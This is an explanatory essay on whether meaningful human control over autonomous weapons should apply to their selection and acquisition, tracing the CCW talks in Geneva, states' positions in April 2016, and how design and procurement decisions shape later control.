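# Applying meaningful human control to the choice and acquisition of weapons, and the objection that the principle is not a legal one

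## Human control, the Geneva weapons talks and the stages in a weapon's life

Meaningful human control is a proposed requirement that people keep substantive, informed control over weapons and attacks, and do more than press a button. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners developed the idea in response to weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons are called lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in the United Nations talks in Geneva. Neither "meaningful human control" nor "lethal autonomous weapons systems" has an agreed legal definition.

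At a meeting in Geneva in April 2016, some states proposed that meaningful human control should be required when a government chooses and acquires a weapon, as well as when soldiers use it. Other states rejected the principle altogether, arguing that it was subjective and rested on premises that are not legal. These are separate disputes, because someone could accept the principle and still doubt that it should apply to procurement.

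### The Convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that may cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The rules on particular weapons, such as land mines and blinding lasers, are in five protocols attached to the Convention. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons law, reminded delegates of the treaty's origins in its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016). States had just agreed that each country should review its own new weapons, and they created the CCW partly because they saw that they would also need a place to ban or restrict weapons together.

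Governments first debated autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), an account by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Later that year the CCW's parties agreed to take up the subject. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW*, explains that the CCW was chosen because it deals with weapons that may be indiscriminate, and the main worry about autonomous weapons was whether they could comply with the rules that protect civilians. France took the initiative and chaired the first meeting, in May 2014, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016). Two more followed, in April 2015 and April 2016. All three were informal meetings with a mandate to discuss the subject, not to negotiate a treaty. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which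 first met in 2017.

The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any state can block a text. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, opposition from a few major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, as reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Convention has 128 parties. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a critical account of the final night, reports that at about two in the morning the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate"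 and the prohibitions had been removed.

Consensus also affects how much the records of the talks can prove. The mandate for the April 2016 meeting, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), required the chair to submit a report "in his personal capacity". Only the recommendations for further work needed everyone's agreement. A line in the chair's report about what some delegations thought is therefore evidence that they made that argument, but it binds nobody. Reports of the later Group of Governmental Experts have a different standing because the Group adopts them by consensus.

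### Three rules that protect civilians

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and the debate on autonomous weapons turns on three of its rules.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects, so that a crew may fire on a tank but not on the bus behind it.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, as it would be if a commander destroyed a full apartment block to kill one sentry.
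- **Precautions** oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, for example by waiting until a market has closed before striking the depot next to it.

Proportionality is the hardest of these rules to write into software. No formula determines when harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and governments disagree about what should count on either side of the balance. The organisation Article 36 stressed this in *Killer Robots* (2013), arguing that the rule requires a human moral judgment and has no definitive solution for a machine to find.

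### Where the phrase came from

That 2013 paper also introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". It criticised British policy. A minister had just assured the House of Lords that weapons systems would always operate under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note suggested otherwise. The note described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then authorises the attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step" further, and "entirely legal" provided that the system assessed the legal principles properly.

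The organisation replied that the doctrine put the minister's promise in doubt. Somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. It asked Britain to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and gave three minimum conditions. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for treating an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must start the attack by a positive act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

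The paper concentrates on attacks, but it also addresses earlier stages in a weapon's life. It urged the government to tell arms companies that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with British policy. It also noted that Britain already reviewed the legality of new weapons, and that reviewers who regarded human involvement as necessary would have to define what kind they meant. Masoud Zamani's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) goes further and links the phrase itself to Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty provision on the review of new weapons (not the organisation of the same name). The 2013 wording gives that link little support, because it applies control to individual attacks and mentions weapon reviews as one place where the lack of a definition would matter.

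The idea caught on quickly. By the organisation's own account in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks at the first Geneva meeting. But people soon began to drop the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, pointed out in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward* that the shortened phrase could refer to control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over attacks. It urged those who used the phrase to say which they meant.

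A fuller statement of the reasoning came in a briefing paper for the April 2016 meeting, Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes was managing partner of the organisation Article 36. They derived the requirement from two premises:

1. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
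2. A person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without clear understanding or awareness, does not have control in a substantive sense.

Suppose an operator sees a red box appear on a screen, has ten seconds to respond, and cannot tell why the software drew the box there. Because a person took part in the attack, this would satisfy a rule that required only some human involvement, but it would not satisfy Roff and Moyes, for the reason given in their premise about the button.

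One premise describes what people find acceptable, and the other is a claim about what counts as control. Neither refers to a treaty or a custom. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that the premises leave a good deal open, including how far away a person may be "in distance and/or time" and still have control. This matters for procurement because an engineer who decides what kinds of object a missile may attack could be years away from any attack, and the premises do not settle whether that decision counts as part of human control over the attack.

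### A weapon's life in order

The table sets out the usual stages, with the people who normally take the decisions at each.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The armed forces describe the task and the conditions for which they need a weapon | Military planners, defence ministry |
| Research and development | Engineers build the weapon, including any sensors and software that recognise targets | Companies, government laboratories |
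| Legal review | Lawyers ask whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use | Government lawyers |
| Testing | Testers measure how the weapon performs and how it fails | Test agencies, armed forces |
| Purchase | The state signs a contract and pays | Defence ministry, those who approve its budget |
| Entry into the arsenal | The forces accept the weapon for service and issue instructions for it | Service chiefs |
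| Training | Crews and commanders learn what the weapon can and cannot do | Armed forces |
| Deployment | Commanders send the weapon to a place where they may need it | Senior commanders |
| Activation | Someone switches the weapon on, in a given place and for a given time | Commander, operator |
| Attack | The weapon applies force to a target | Operator, or the weapon's own sensors and software |
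| Assessment afterwards | Investigators establish what the weapon hit and who must answer for it | Commanders, investigators, courts |

The acquisition phase begins with the requirement for a weapon and ends when the weapon enters the arsenal. Real programmes are less tidy than the table. A state that buys a finished weapon from abroad does little or no development of its own, testing can continue long after the purchase, and lawyers may review a design more than once.

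A soldier with a rifle sees someone, aims and fires, so activation and attack are practically one event. An autonomous weapon fires some time after a person activates it, when its sensors find something that matches a stored description. The last human act may therefore come before anyone knows what the target will be. In that case, more depends on earlier stages, such as how the engineers described the target and what the testers learned about errors.

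Weapons of this kind have been in service for years. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, counts as autonomous under some definitions, as Boulanin notes. It would not count under the British doctrine of 2011, which reserved the word for machines with a human level of understanding. As the organisation Article 36 described it, the case that such guns are lawful rests on the operator understanding how the sensors work and controlling where and for how long they are active. The operator exercises that control at activation, but the understanding has to come earlier, from the design, the tests and the training.

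### Three meanings of "selection"

The word "selection" means different things at different points in this sequence. For example, a defence ministry selects a weapon for its arsenal when it compares several defensive guns for ships and buys one, years before any battle. When a missile approaches a ship on patrol, the captain selects a weapon for that engagement by deciding to rely on the gun rather than on decoys. Target selection follows, when the gun's radar picks out one object in the sky and the gun fires at it.

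In the literature on autonomous weapons, "choice" nearly always means the choice of targets. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to delegates at the April 2016 meeting, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would "select and engage targets without meaningful human control". Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* summarises four arrangements distinguished by Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. A person may choose the target, pick one from a list that the program suggests, approve the program's choice before the attack, or have a short time to veto it. All four describe a person's part in a single decision close to the moment of attack, and none concerns which weapons a state should own.

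In 2016, some states proposed human control over the selection of weapons. The proposal is new only if "selection" means choosing a weapon for the arsenal. It would then apply to officials, engineers and lawyers who may never see a battlefield, before there is any target or attack to judge. If "selection" means the choice of targets, the proposal repeats what campaigners had said since 2013. It also adds little if the word means a commander's choice of weapon for one attack, because commanders must already take feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack, with a view to sparing civilians.

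The opposite mistake is to treat careful acquisition as enough. The proposal was for control at acquisition as well as in use. A ministry that had chosen its gun with great care would have met one part of it, but would still have to account for what the captain knew and could do when the gun was on.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds that most policymakers and scholars accept the need for some human judgment in the life of these weapons, and that a growing number accept that people may exercise it before deployment. It also finds that what they have agreed on in practice is often unclear. Zamani reports that those who favour control also differ on where it should apply. The International Committee of the Red Cross ties it to a weapon's critical functions, while some states want it at every stage, including design and development.

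The legal form of the requirement is just as unsettled. Treaties and state practice can confirm or refute a claim that a rule already binds states, but the absence of a rule from existing law is no argument against a proposal to adopt it. The organisation Article 36 was making a proposal in 2013, and acknowledged that existing law did not explicitly require meaningful human control over every attack. Speakers in Geneva have not always made clear whether they were describing existing law or proposing a new rule. It therefore remains open at which of these stages a person must be in control, and what kind of rule would require it.

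## What states said in April 2016

Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany chaired the meeting, which ran from 11 to 15 April 2016. Wareham counted delegations from 94 countries, up from 87 in 2014 and 90 in 2015. Most of the states that addressed the point agreed that lethal autonomous weapons systems did not exist yet, although they did not agree on what the weapons would be. Biontino opened the meeting by suggesting that views were converging on the principle that "lethal force should not be delegated to machines without possibility of human intervention". This is a fairly low bar, since even a person with a few seconds to veto an attack has the possibility of intervening, and many of the delegations that wanted human control wanted more than that.

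The agenda covered autonomy, definitions, international humanitarian law, human rights and ethics, and security. Human control came up under nearly all of these headings. Acquisition came up mainly on the Wednesday, when the chair set aside time for the legal review of new weapons. Several governments described their review procedures, and China and India raised doubts about relying on such reviews.

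### The chair's report as evidence

Biontino's report is UN document CCW/CONF.V/2, which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates to 10 June 2016. He had begun each day by summing up the previous day's discussion, and he built the report from those summaries. Late on the Friday afternoon he presented a 16-page draft and invited comments. Wareham reports that four delegations responded, those of China, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. According to the speaking log in the United Nations' *Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), together they spoke for a little over three minutes. Delegates spent more than four hours that week negotiating the recommendations for future work.

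This imbalance makes sense, because only the recommendations needed consensus. The meeting did not adopt the chair's report, so a government that disliked a sentence in it could leave it unchallenged without conceding anything. The recommendations are in an annex to the report, so both texts have the same document number. A citation of CCW/CONF.V/2 can therefore refer either to the recommendations, which all the participating parties accepted, or to the chair's own account of the debate.

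Such a summary may reveal little about support for an idea, as an earlier example shows. Article 36, the organisation, quoted the draft report of the 2014 meeting, in which the chair wrote that "many interventions" had stressed the usefulness of meaningful human control and that "other delegations" thought the concept needed further study. This does not show which governments held either view, or how many. An intervention is a speech, and one delegation can make several. Nobody voted on either proposition. A government's own statement is much better evidence of its position.

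The United States and the organisation Article 36 published their opening statements in full. For most other delegations, the remarks discussed here come from Wareham's account, which draws on statements posted online and on notes taken by campaigners and by students at Harvard Law School. Wareham coordinated a campaign for a ban, and this may have affected which remarks she included. Still, she recorded many remarks that were unwelcome to the campaign, including refusals to support a ban or a moratorium.

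### Delegations that raised acquisition

Wareham's account does not record any named state explicitly proposing to apply meaningful human control to the selection and acquisition of weapons. Several delegations came close to this, from quite different starting points.

Algeria wanted a treaty that would prohibit states from acquiring lethal autonomous weapons systems, and from designing, developing, testing, deploying, transferring or using them. Costa Rica spoke next and said that states should ban these weapons before anyone built them, as they had done with blinding lasers.

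A ban on acquisition limits which weapons a defence ministry may buy, while a requirement of human control during acquisition governs how it buys them, especially who must understand the weapon and take responsibility for the choice. The definition of the banned weapons could connect the two. Poland said it preferred to define fully autonomous weapons "in terms of meaningful human control". On the same day Richard Moyes, speaking as an invited expert, proposed defining LAWS as weapons systems with elements of autonomy that operate without meaningful human control.

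If a treaty combined Algeria's prohibition with a definition like this, an official would have to determine, before signing a contract for a new missile, whether the people who later used it could control it. The official would need evidence about the sensors, the software and the conditions in which the armed forces planned to use the missile. Meaningful human control would then be a test for procurement, even though people would exercise that control when using the missile. This is an inference from combining the positions, and Wareham does not record Algeria, Poland or Moyes as drawing it.

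Later in the week Poland asked for an emphasis on "human control over the decision-making and not over the effects". On this view a commander could have sufficient control over an attack without determining everything that happened after the weapon was fired. An official assessing the missile would presumably look at which decisions it left to people, and would not reject it merely because its effects were partly uncertain.

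The Netherlands announced a new policy at the meeting of not supporting the deployment of weapons systems that lacked meaningful human control. It also said it could not support a moratorium, and it promised to review the policy in five years. As Wareham reports it, the policy applies to deployment, so it does not by itself stop a government from funding research on such a weapon or buying one, though a ministry would have little reason to buy a weapon it could not deploy.

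Two days later, in the session on legal reviews, the Dutch delegation suggested a guide to best practices that could include, for example, meaningful human control over the deployment of autonomous weapons. This is one of the closest links between human control and acquisition that Wareham attributes to a named state. Reviewers would check during acquisition that commanders and operators could exercise control once the weapon was deployed. The delegation did not make the stronger claim that the reviewers themselves exercise human control over future attacks.

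The organisation Article 36 took a similar but more tentative line. In its opening statement, it suggested that it might be useful to study how weapon reviews could assess meaningful human control "in some or all circumstances". Circumstances matter because a crew may understand very well what a defensive gun will fire at on the open sea, but have much less idea what it will do near a busy harbour. A reviewer would need to decide whether control on the open sea is enough to approve the gun, perhaps with instructions that forbid its use near busy harbours.

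In a briefing paper for the same meeting, Article 36 (2016) welcomed efforts to improve national reviews and get more states to carry them out, but argued that reviews alone were an insufficient response to autonomous weapons. Its main demand was still human control over individual attacks. Its reason was that international humanitarian law addresses the people who make decisions about those attacks, so the law would no longer work in the same way if machines took over those functions.

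In the American opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) described the relationship between human and machine as a technical challenge that developers should review from the start of a weapon's development. He said this relationship extends through the development and use of a system and is not limited to the moment when someone decides to engage a target. He also pointed to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which adds requirements to the normal American acquisition process for weapons with certain autonomous functions.

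However, the United States was not asking for an international obligation. The directive was national policy, and Meier said it neither encouraged nor prohibited the development of lethal autonomous weapons systems. He proposed a legally non-binding document for the CCW that would describe a comprehensive weapons review process and the policy, technical, legal and operational practices that states could use in it. The American delegation added in the Wednesday session that reviewers of weapons with autonomous functions should pay particular attention to whether the weapon was sufficiently predictable and reliable.

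Meier also said that the talks concerned future weapons and did not cover existing defensive systems such as Patriot, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, or Aegis, which does a similar job for warships. The British delegation likewise wanted to exclude existing highly automated weapons. If other states accepted these limits, a new rule on acquisition would apply only to future purchases, so governments would not have to re-examine the automated weapons they already owned.

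Jai Galliott, an academic at the University of New South Wales, went further than any of these delegations. He told the meeting that humans could remain in meaningful control even if they were not involved in the decision to use lethal force. He recommended that armed forces use the weapons carefully, and that governments set up a mechanism to hold designers, engineers and others involved in development accountable. If Galliott is right, decisions made years in advance could substitute for a human decision at the time of the attack. This was incompatible with the position of the campaign, which demanded control over the selection of targets and over every individual attack.

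Some governments also placed the essential control close to the attack. New Zealand wanted people to retain control over a weapon's critical functions, which it defined as selecting, engaging and tracking a target. Cuba considered it essential that a human controller oversee targeting and attack. Neither position rules out additional control during acquisition, but both make it hard to read the 2016 debate as a general shift of control from the battlefield to procurement.

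### Doubts about the phrase

Meier said that many delegations and experts had described "meaningful human control" as subjective and therefore difficult to understand, and that the United States shared their concerns. He questioned whether the phrase would help advance the discussion. The American alternative was "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the delegation explained in a three-page statement on the Tuesday.

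Meier made both this complaint and the argument for looking at the human role from the start of development in the same speech, and for him the two went together. He preferred to speak of judgment because people make relevant decisions throughout the life of a weapon, and he seems to have taken "control" to suggest something narrower. His government was among the most sceptical of the phrase and also among the most interested in the stages before use, so the two disputes about human control did not divide the delegations into the same two groups.

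The next day, the organisation Article 36 argued that human judgment implies at least some human control. This argument brings the formulas closer together but does not show that they require the same thing. An engineer may exercise a great deal of judgment over how a weapon recognises tanks and have no control over where a commander later sends it.

Russia asked what meaningful human control meant and what counted as lethality. It called the definition of LAWS complex and declined to offer one. As reported, Russia was not rejecting the principle by asking these questions, although a delegation that keeps asking for definitions without offering any can also slow a negotiation.

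That suspicion was common among campaigners. Acheson (2016) observed in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons* that many delegations called clear definitions necessary, but that many of them seemed to prefer definitions so futuristic that they might never affect any weapon their governments were considering. The British definition is a plausible example. The United Kingdom described a fully autonomous lethal weapon system as one that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, including why the commander wanted something done. Like the British doctrine of 2011, this definition left out weapons that find and attack targets unaided but cannot understand such intent. The British delegation argued that it was too soon to ban something that states could not define.

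Governments on both sides of the debate over a ban had doubts about the phrase, which could seem too weak as well as too vague. Pakistan, the first country to call for a ban, acknowledged that meaningful human control had "gained some traction", but thought it provided an approach to increasingly autonomous weapons without answering the technological, legal and moral requirements. New Zealand thought the adjective mattered less, and said that states must retain human control whether they understood it as meaningful, appropriate or effective.

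The other objection, that the principle rests on premises that are not legal, is harder to attribute to a particular government. Meier's complaint was about clarity. Pakistan said that the phrase did not settle the legal requirements, which is different from saying that its premises are not legal. In Wareham's account, no named state rejects the principle for that reason, so attributing the objection to the United States or Russia, for example, would be a guess.

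Some delegations took positions consistent with the objection that meaningful human control is not a legal principle. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey said that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient to deal with the challenges, and a government that believes this may well ask why it needs a further principle. But the Dutch delegation also made meaningful human control a condition of deployment, so a government can consider existing law sufficient and still accept the principle.

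Switzerland started from the law. In its working paper, it suggested focusing on tasks instead of control, and described LAWS as weapons systems that can carry out tasks governed by international humanitarian law, partly or fully replacing a human in the use of force. Under this approach, one would ask whether a person or a machine performs a task, such as telling a soldier from a civilian, and then whether the result complies with the law. New Zealand and Canada spoke favourably of this compliance-based approach, and Russia called the working definition interesting. None of these statements amounts to a finding that human control has no legal basis, and Norway and Brazil both remarked that the existing rules seemed to presuppose human decisions or actions.

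### The compromise on "appropriate human involvement"

Biontino, the chair, gave delegates his first draft of the recommendations on the Tuesday, while non-governmental organisations were still making their opening statements. He then held three rounds of informal consultations, on Wednesday evening and over lunch on Thursday and Friday. At the first, Wareham asked states to keep clear language on human control. States agreed to the fourth version on the final afternoon.

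The agreed text attached "critical importance" to governments' views on "appropriate human involvement" in lethal force and on delegating the use of such force. It included neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate levels of human judgment". In his closing remarks, Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between the two formulas. Wareham called the phrase awkward. The consultations were off the record, and she does not identify the delegation that suggested the wording.

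The compromise took "appropriate" from the American formula and replaced "control" and "judgment" with the weaker "involvement". Even the person in Roff and Moyes's premise who simply presses the button is involved in the attack, and the recommendations gave no standard for deciding whether that involvement is appropriate. Someone who had found "meaningful" too subjective had no obvious reason to prefer "appropriate", except that the new phrase committed governments to less.

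The April 2016 recommendations committed states to very little. They stressed the importance of *views* on human involvement, which made it a subject for discussion, but they did not require any government to ensure that a person was involved or specify when the involvement had to occur. The text is therefore compatible with two readings. A supporter of control during acquisition could argue that engineers and procurement officials are involved with regard to lethal force because they help determine what a weapon will later attack. A supporter of control over each attack could reply that the accompanying words about delegation refer to the moment when a machine takes over the decision.

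Acquisition did come up in the negotiations in another form, through a reference to weapons reviews. India said it was "willing to live with" this reference but asked to add the words "in the context of LAWS", and the other delegations accepted. The added words limited the reference to the subject of the talks, so it could not easily be read as a statement about how governments should review weapons in general.

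Several delegations agreed with reservations. China said it was not satisfied with the text but could live with it, and Cuba accepted it as a compromise. Russia described the recommendations as informal and said they would not prejudge the Review Conference. It considered more formal discussions premature because delegations still disagreed about the subject and scope of the talks. Biontino declared the decision adopted at about ten to six.

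### From recommendation to formal body

Under the recommendations, the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all interested states, to explore and agree on possible recommendations on options. The Group would identify the characteristics of LAWS and work towards a definition. It would also consider how international law applied to the weapons, ethical questions, effects on the threshold for armed conflict, and the risks of an arms race and of the weapons spreading to armed groups. The campaign thought the proposed mandate unambitious and wanted the Group to produce more than options.

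In April many states supported having the Group meet for about six weeks spread over 2017 and 2018, but the recommendations left "the appropriate period of time" to further consultations. Biontino presented his report to a preparatory committee on 1 September. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reported that the idea of a Group again had widespread support there.

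On 16 December 2016, the Review Conference established the Group and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017. The Group was to adhere to "the agreed recommendations contained in document CCW/CONF.V/2" and report to the CCW's parties later that year. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) reproduces the decision.

The word "agreed" identifies which part of the document the Group had to follow. Governments gave it the annex as its instructions, which included the topic of appropriate human involvement. They did not endorse Biontino's summary of the arguments, so delegations that wanted human control to cover procurement would have to make their case again in the new Group, as would those that rejected the principle as subjective or not legal. The Group would have about two working weeks for this and every other topic on the list. Reaching Critical Will judged that states had taken "the most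 minimal steps possible" on each of the issues before the conference.

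## What decisions before use can and cannot control

The case for extending human control to acquisition rests on the gap between activating an autonomous weapon and its firing. Six months before the April 2016 meeting, the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises the Dutch government, addressed this gap in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report it wrote with a committee of international lawyers. The council concluded that the definitive decision to use force is made when someone deploys and activates the weapon, rather than when it fires.

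By the time a weapon is used, engineers and procurement officials have already fixed what its sensor can detect and how long it can fly. The Council wanted commanders to know how likely a system was to misinterpret its sensor data, and whether its stored description of a target could also match things that were not targets.

### What each decision fixes

Engineers begin with a description of the target that software can compare with sensor data. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over an area and attacks radar installations that meet its stored criteria. Its operators know what type of target it will attack but not which individual ones. A radar can be identified by its signal, but heat and shape are less reliable evidence. The Advisory Council on International Affairs used an example from the organisation Article 36, in which a weapon that detects vehicles by their infrared emissions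 and shape might attack a school bus. No description can establish whether a matching object is a lawful target at the time of the attack. A lorry that carried ammunition in the morning may carry patients in the afternoon without looking any different.

Mistakes in the description or the choice of sensor can be hard to correct later. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, an American naval mine tethered to the seabed, compares what it detects with stored submarine signatures and launches a torpedo if it finds a match. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the International Committee of the Red Cross's report on an expert meeting held that March, nobody could communicate with these mines after laying them, so nobody could update the signatures.

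Fuel, batteries and software determine how long a weapon can search and how much ground it can cover. At the ICRC meeting, Heather Roff described loitering munitions, which search an area until they find a target. One could fly for four hours with a range of 200 kilometres, and another for 30 minutes with a range of 40 kilometres. Both still needed a person to approve the target at the time of the meeting. A commander can order a shorter search than the design allows but not a longer one, so a limit in the purchase requirement sets the longest search a commander can order.

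Designers also decide whether an operator can intervene after launch. The Sea Hake torpedo stays connected to its operator by a cable, so the operator can redirect it. The MU90 torpedo has no such connection and finds its target submarine with its own sensors, so a captain who begins to doubt the target after launch can do nothing. Remote links can also fail. Zamani's essay for the Lieber Institute mentions Russia's Uran-9, a ground robot whose remote control frequently malfunctioned in Syria. A buyer who asks for a link therefore also has to decide what the weapon should do when the link fails.

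The display affects what an operator can find out in the time available. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down. The design of the system's user interfaces contributed to this mistake. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that official investigators found Aegis had performed as designed, but that the navy, after seven years of research into the incident, changed the interfaces to remove obvious sources of error.

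Even a very good display cannot give the operator more time. ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 blog post, notes that some ship defences go from detection to response within seconds. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. People who review a system's choices one by one are also prone to this bias. Training and experience may reduce it, but only if the crew can understand roughly how the system fails. With some AI software, even the programmers cannot follow the calculations.

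Before accepting a weapon, officials have to choose a tolerable error rate and the conditions in which to measure it. The ICRC reported that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous weapons and no settled view of how reliable they should be. A result from a desert range may be a poor guide to how a weapon will perform in a port city. It can also go out of date if the software continues to learn, and one participant argued that a weapon that had modified itself this way would be a new weapon and need a new legal review. The choice of test conditions has since become more pressing. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that armed forces already use some loitering munitions with AI that helps to recognise targets, usually with human approval. These generally rely on computer vision, so the value of a test depends heavily on how closely its images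 resemble the place of the attack.

### An example with invented figures

How much a purchase decision can achieve is easier to see with numbers. The figures here are invented. Suppose a munition searches for armoured vehicles and sweeps 100 square kilometres an hour. It meets 0.5 civilian look-alikes per square kilometre, such as tractors and diggers, and misidentifies 2% of them. The expected number of misidentifications is

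search rate × time × look-alikes per square kilometre × error rate.

For a one-hour flight, this gives 100 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1.0. Suppose the defence ministry's purchase requirement makes the munition shut itself down after 12 minutes. It then searches 20 square kilometres, and the expected number falls to 0.2. But if a commander sends the same munition to an area with 5 look-alikes per square kilometre, the expected number rises to 2.0, twice the figure for the munition without the time limit in the original area.

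| Flight | Look-alikes per sq km | Look-alikes met | Expected misidentifications | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 | 64% |
| 12 minutes | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 12 minutes | 5 | 100 | 2.0 | 87% |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent. It is the more useful column for a munition with a single warhead, which can strike only once no matter how many objects it would have misidentified. However, the chance of a wrong strike is lower if the munition finds a real target first.

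Under the cap, a munition that searches a fifth of the ground will also find only about a fifth of the real targets. A commander who still needs the whole 100 square kilometres searched could launch five munitions in turn, which would bring the expected number of misidentifications back to 1.0. The ministry would then have five human decisions instead of one. Before each launch, the commander can look at newer information, and can stop after the first munition goes wrong. The cap is a form of control because it limits how much ground a single decision covers, but it does not limit the total harm.

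To bring the figure for the crowded place down to 0.2 by design alone, the ministry would have to cap the flight at 72 seconds or cut the error rate to 0.2%. A cap that short would make the weapon nearly useless, and the engineers may not be able to cut the error rate that far. Forbidding use wherever look-alikes exceed 0.5 per square kilometre would be more sensible. But someone would then have to find out how many look-alikes are in the valley on the day of use, which no official can do when signing the contract.

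The official also cannot judge whether 0.2 expected misidentifications would be proportionate, because nobody knows the military advantage until there is an attack to consider. That number might be tolerable if the munition could stop an armoured assault on a town, but hard to defend if its target was one abandoned vehicle.

The terms in the calculation are close to the four risk factors that the Advisory Council on International Affairs took from the organisation Article 36. Risk to civilians rises, and control over the consequences falls, when a weapon operates for longer, covers a wider area, uses a broader description of its targets, or is deployed where more people and objects might match that description. A purchase requirement can cap the first two factors and narrow the third. It can affect the fourth only through instructions that a commander must apply.

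### Control before, during and after conflict

The briefing paper that Roff and Moyes wrote for the April 2016 meeting offers a framework for dividing up this work. They began with technology in general and asked what gives people control over it. They arrived at four elements:

1. The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected within known limits, seldom fails, fails without catastrophe when it does, and lets users find out why it acted as it did.
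2. The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will operate.
3. A person acts while that information is still relevant, and someone or something can intervene in time.
4. People are accountable to a certain standard, and they know it beforehand.

Roff and Moyes then applied the elements to the periods before, during and after the fighting. The first period includes design, development, acquisition and training, which largely determine how predictable and reliable a weapon is. But Roff and Moyes stressed that predictability also depends on the circumstances of use. Designers should therefore supply guidance and constraints along with the weapon. For example, a munition with a 2% error rate is predictable only to a commander who knows the conditions in which testers measured that rate.

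They doubted that companies and acquisition specialists would do this unprompted. There was no agreement on what form of human control engineers should build in, and secrecy limited the public discussion that might have produced one. They thought it might be unreasonable to expect "responsible innovation" unless somebody outside the process demanded meaningful human control. This is probably the best argument for naming acquisition in an international rule, since a requirement that applied only to commanders would affect engineers late and indirectly.

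Still, Roff and Moyes hold that control must be embedded in development and in systems of accountability because control is needed over attacks. They placed the requirement at the tactical level, the lowest level at which a person must make a legal judgment. A general who approves a campaign does not control each attack within it by doing so, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order. A procurement official's approval is even further removed from individual attacks than the general's, so it cannot meet the requirement either.

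Much then depends on how large an "attack" can be. At the ICRC meeting, Moyes accepted that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but he argued that it needs some boundary in space and time. Otherwise a commander could describe a day's search over a whole province as a single attack and judge it only once. He gave the example of a group of fighting vehicles. It may be reasonable to treat them as one objective while they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about, but the commander knows less about their surroundings the more they spread out, and existing law does not specify where to draw the line.

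Procurement could help here in a way neither of them spelled out. A munition that cannot fly for more than 12 minutes makes it difficult to stretch the meaning of "attack", however lawyers later define the word.

### The wider loop and the targeting process

People often describe human control by whether a person is "in the loop" (approves each target), "on the loop" (can intervene) or "out of the loop" (cannot intervene after activation). The Advisory Council on International Affairs objected that this describes only a narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and engages a target. That loop sits within a wider one, the whole process by which armed forces set objectives, choose targets, choose a weapon and plan its use. People outside the narrow loop can still play a decisive part in the wider one, so the Council thought a weapon like the Harpy could be under meaningful human control even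 though nobody can call off an attack once the weapon is active.

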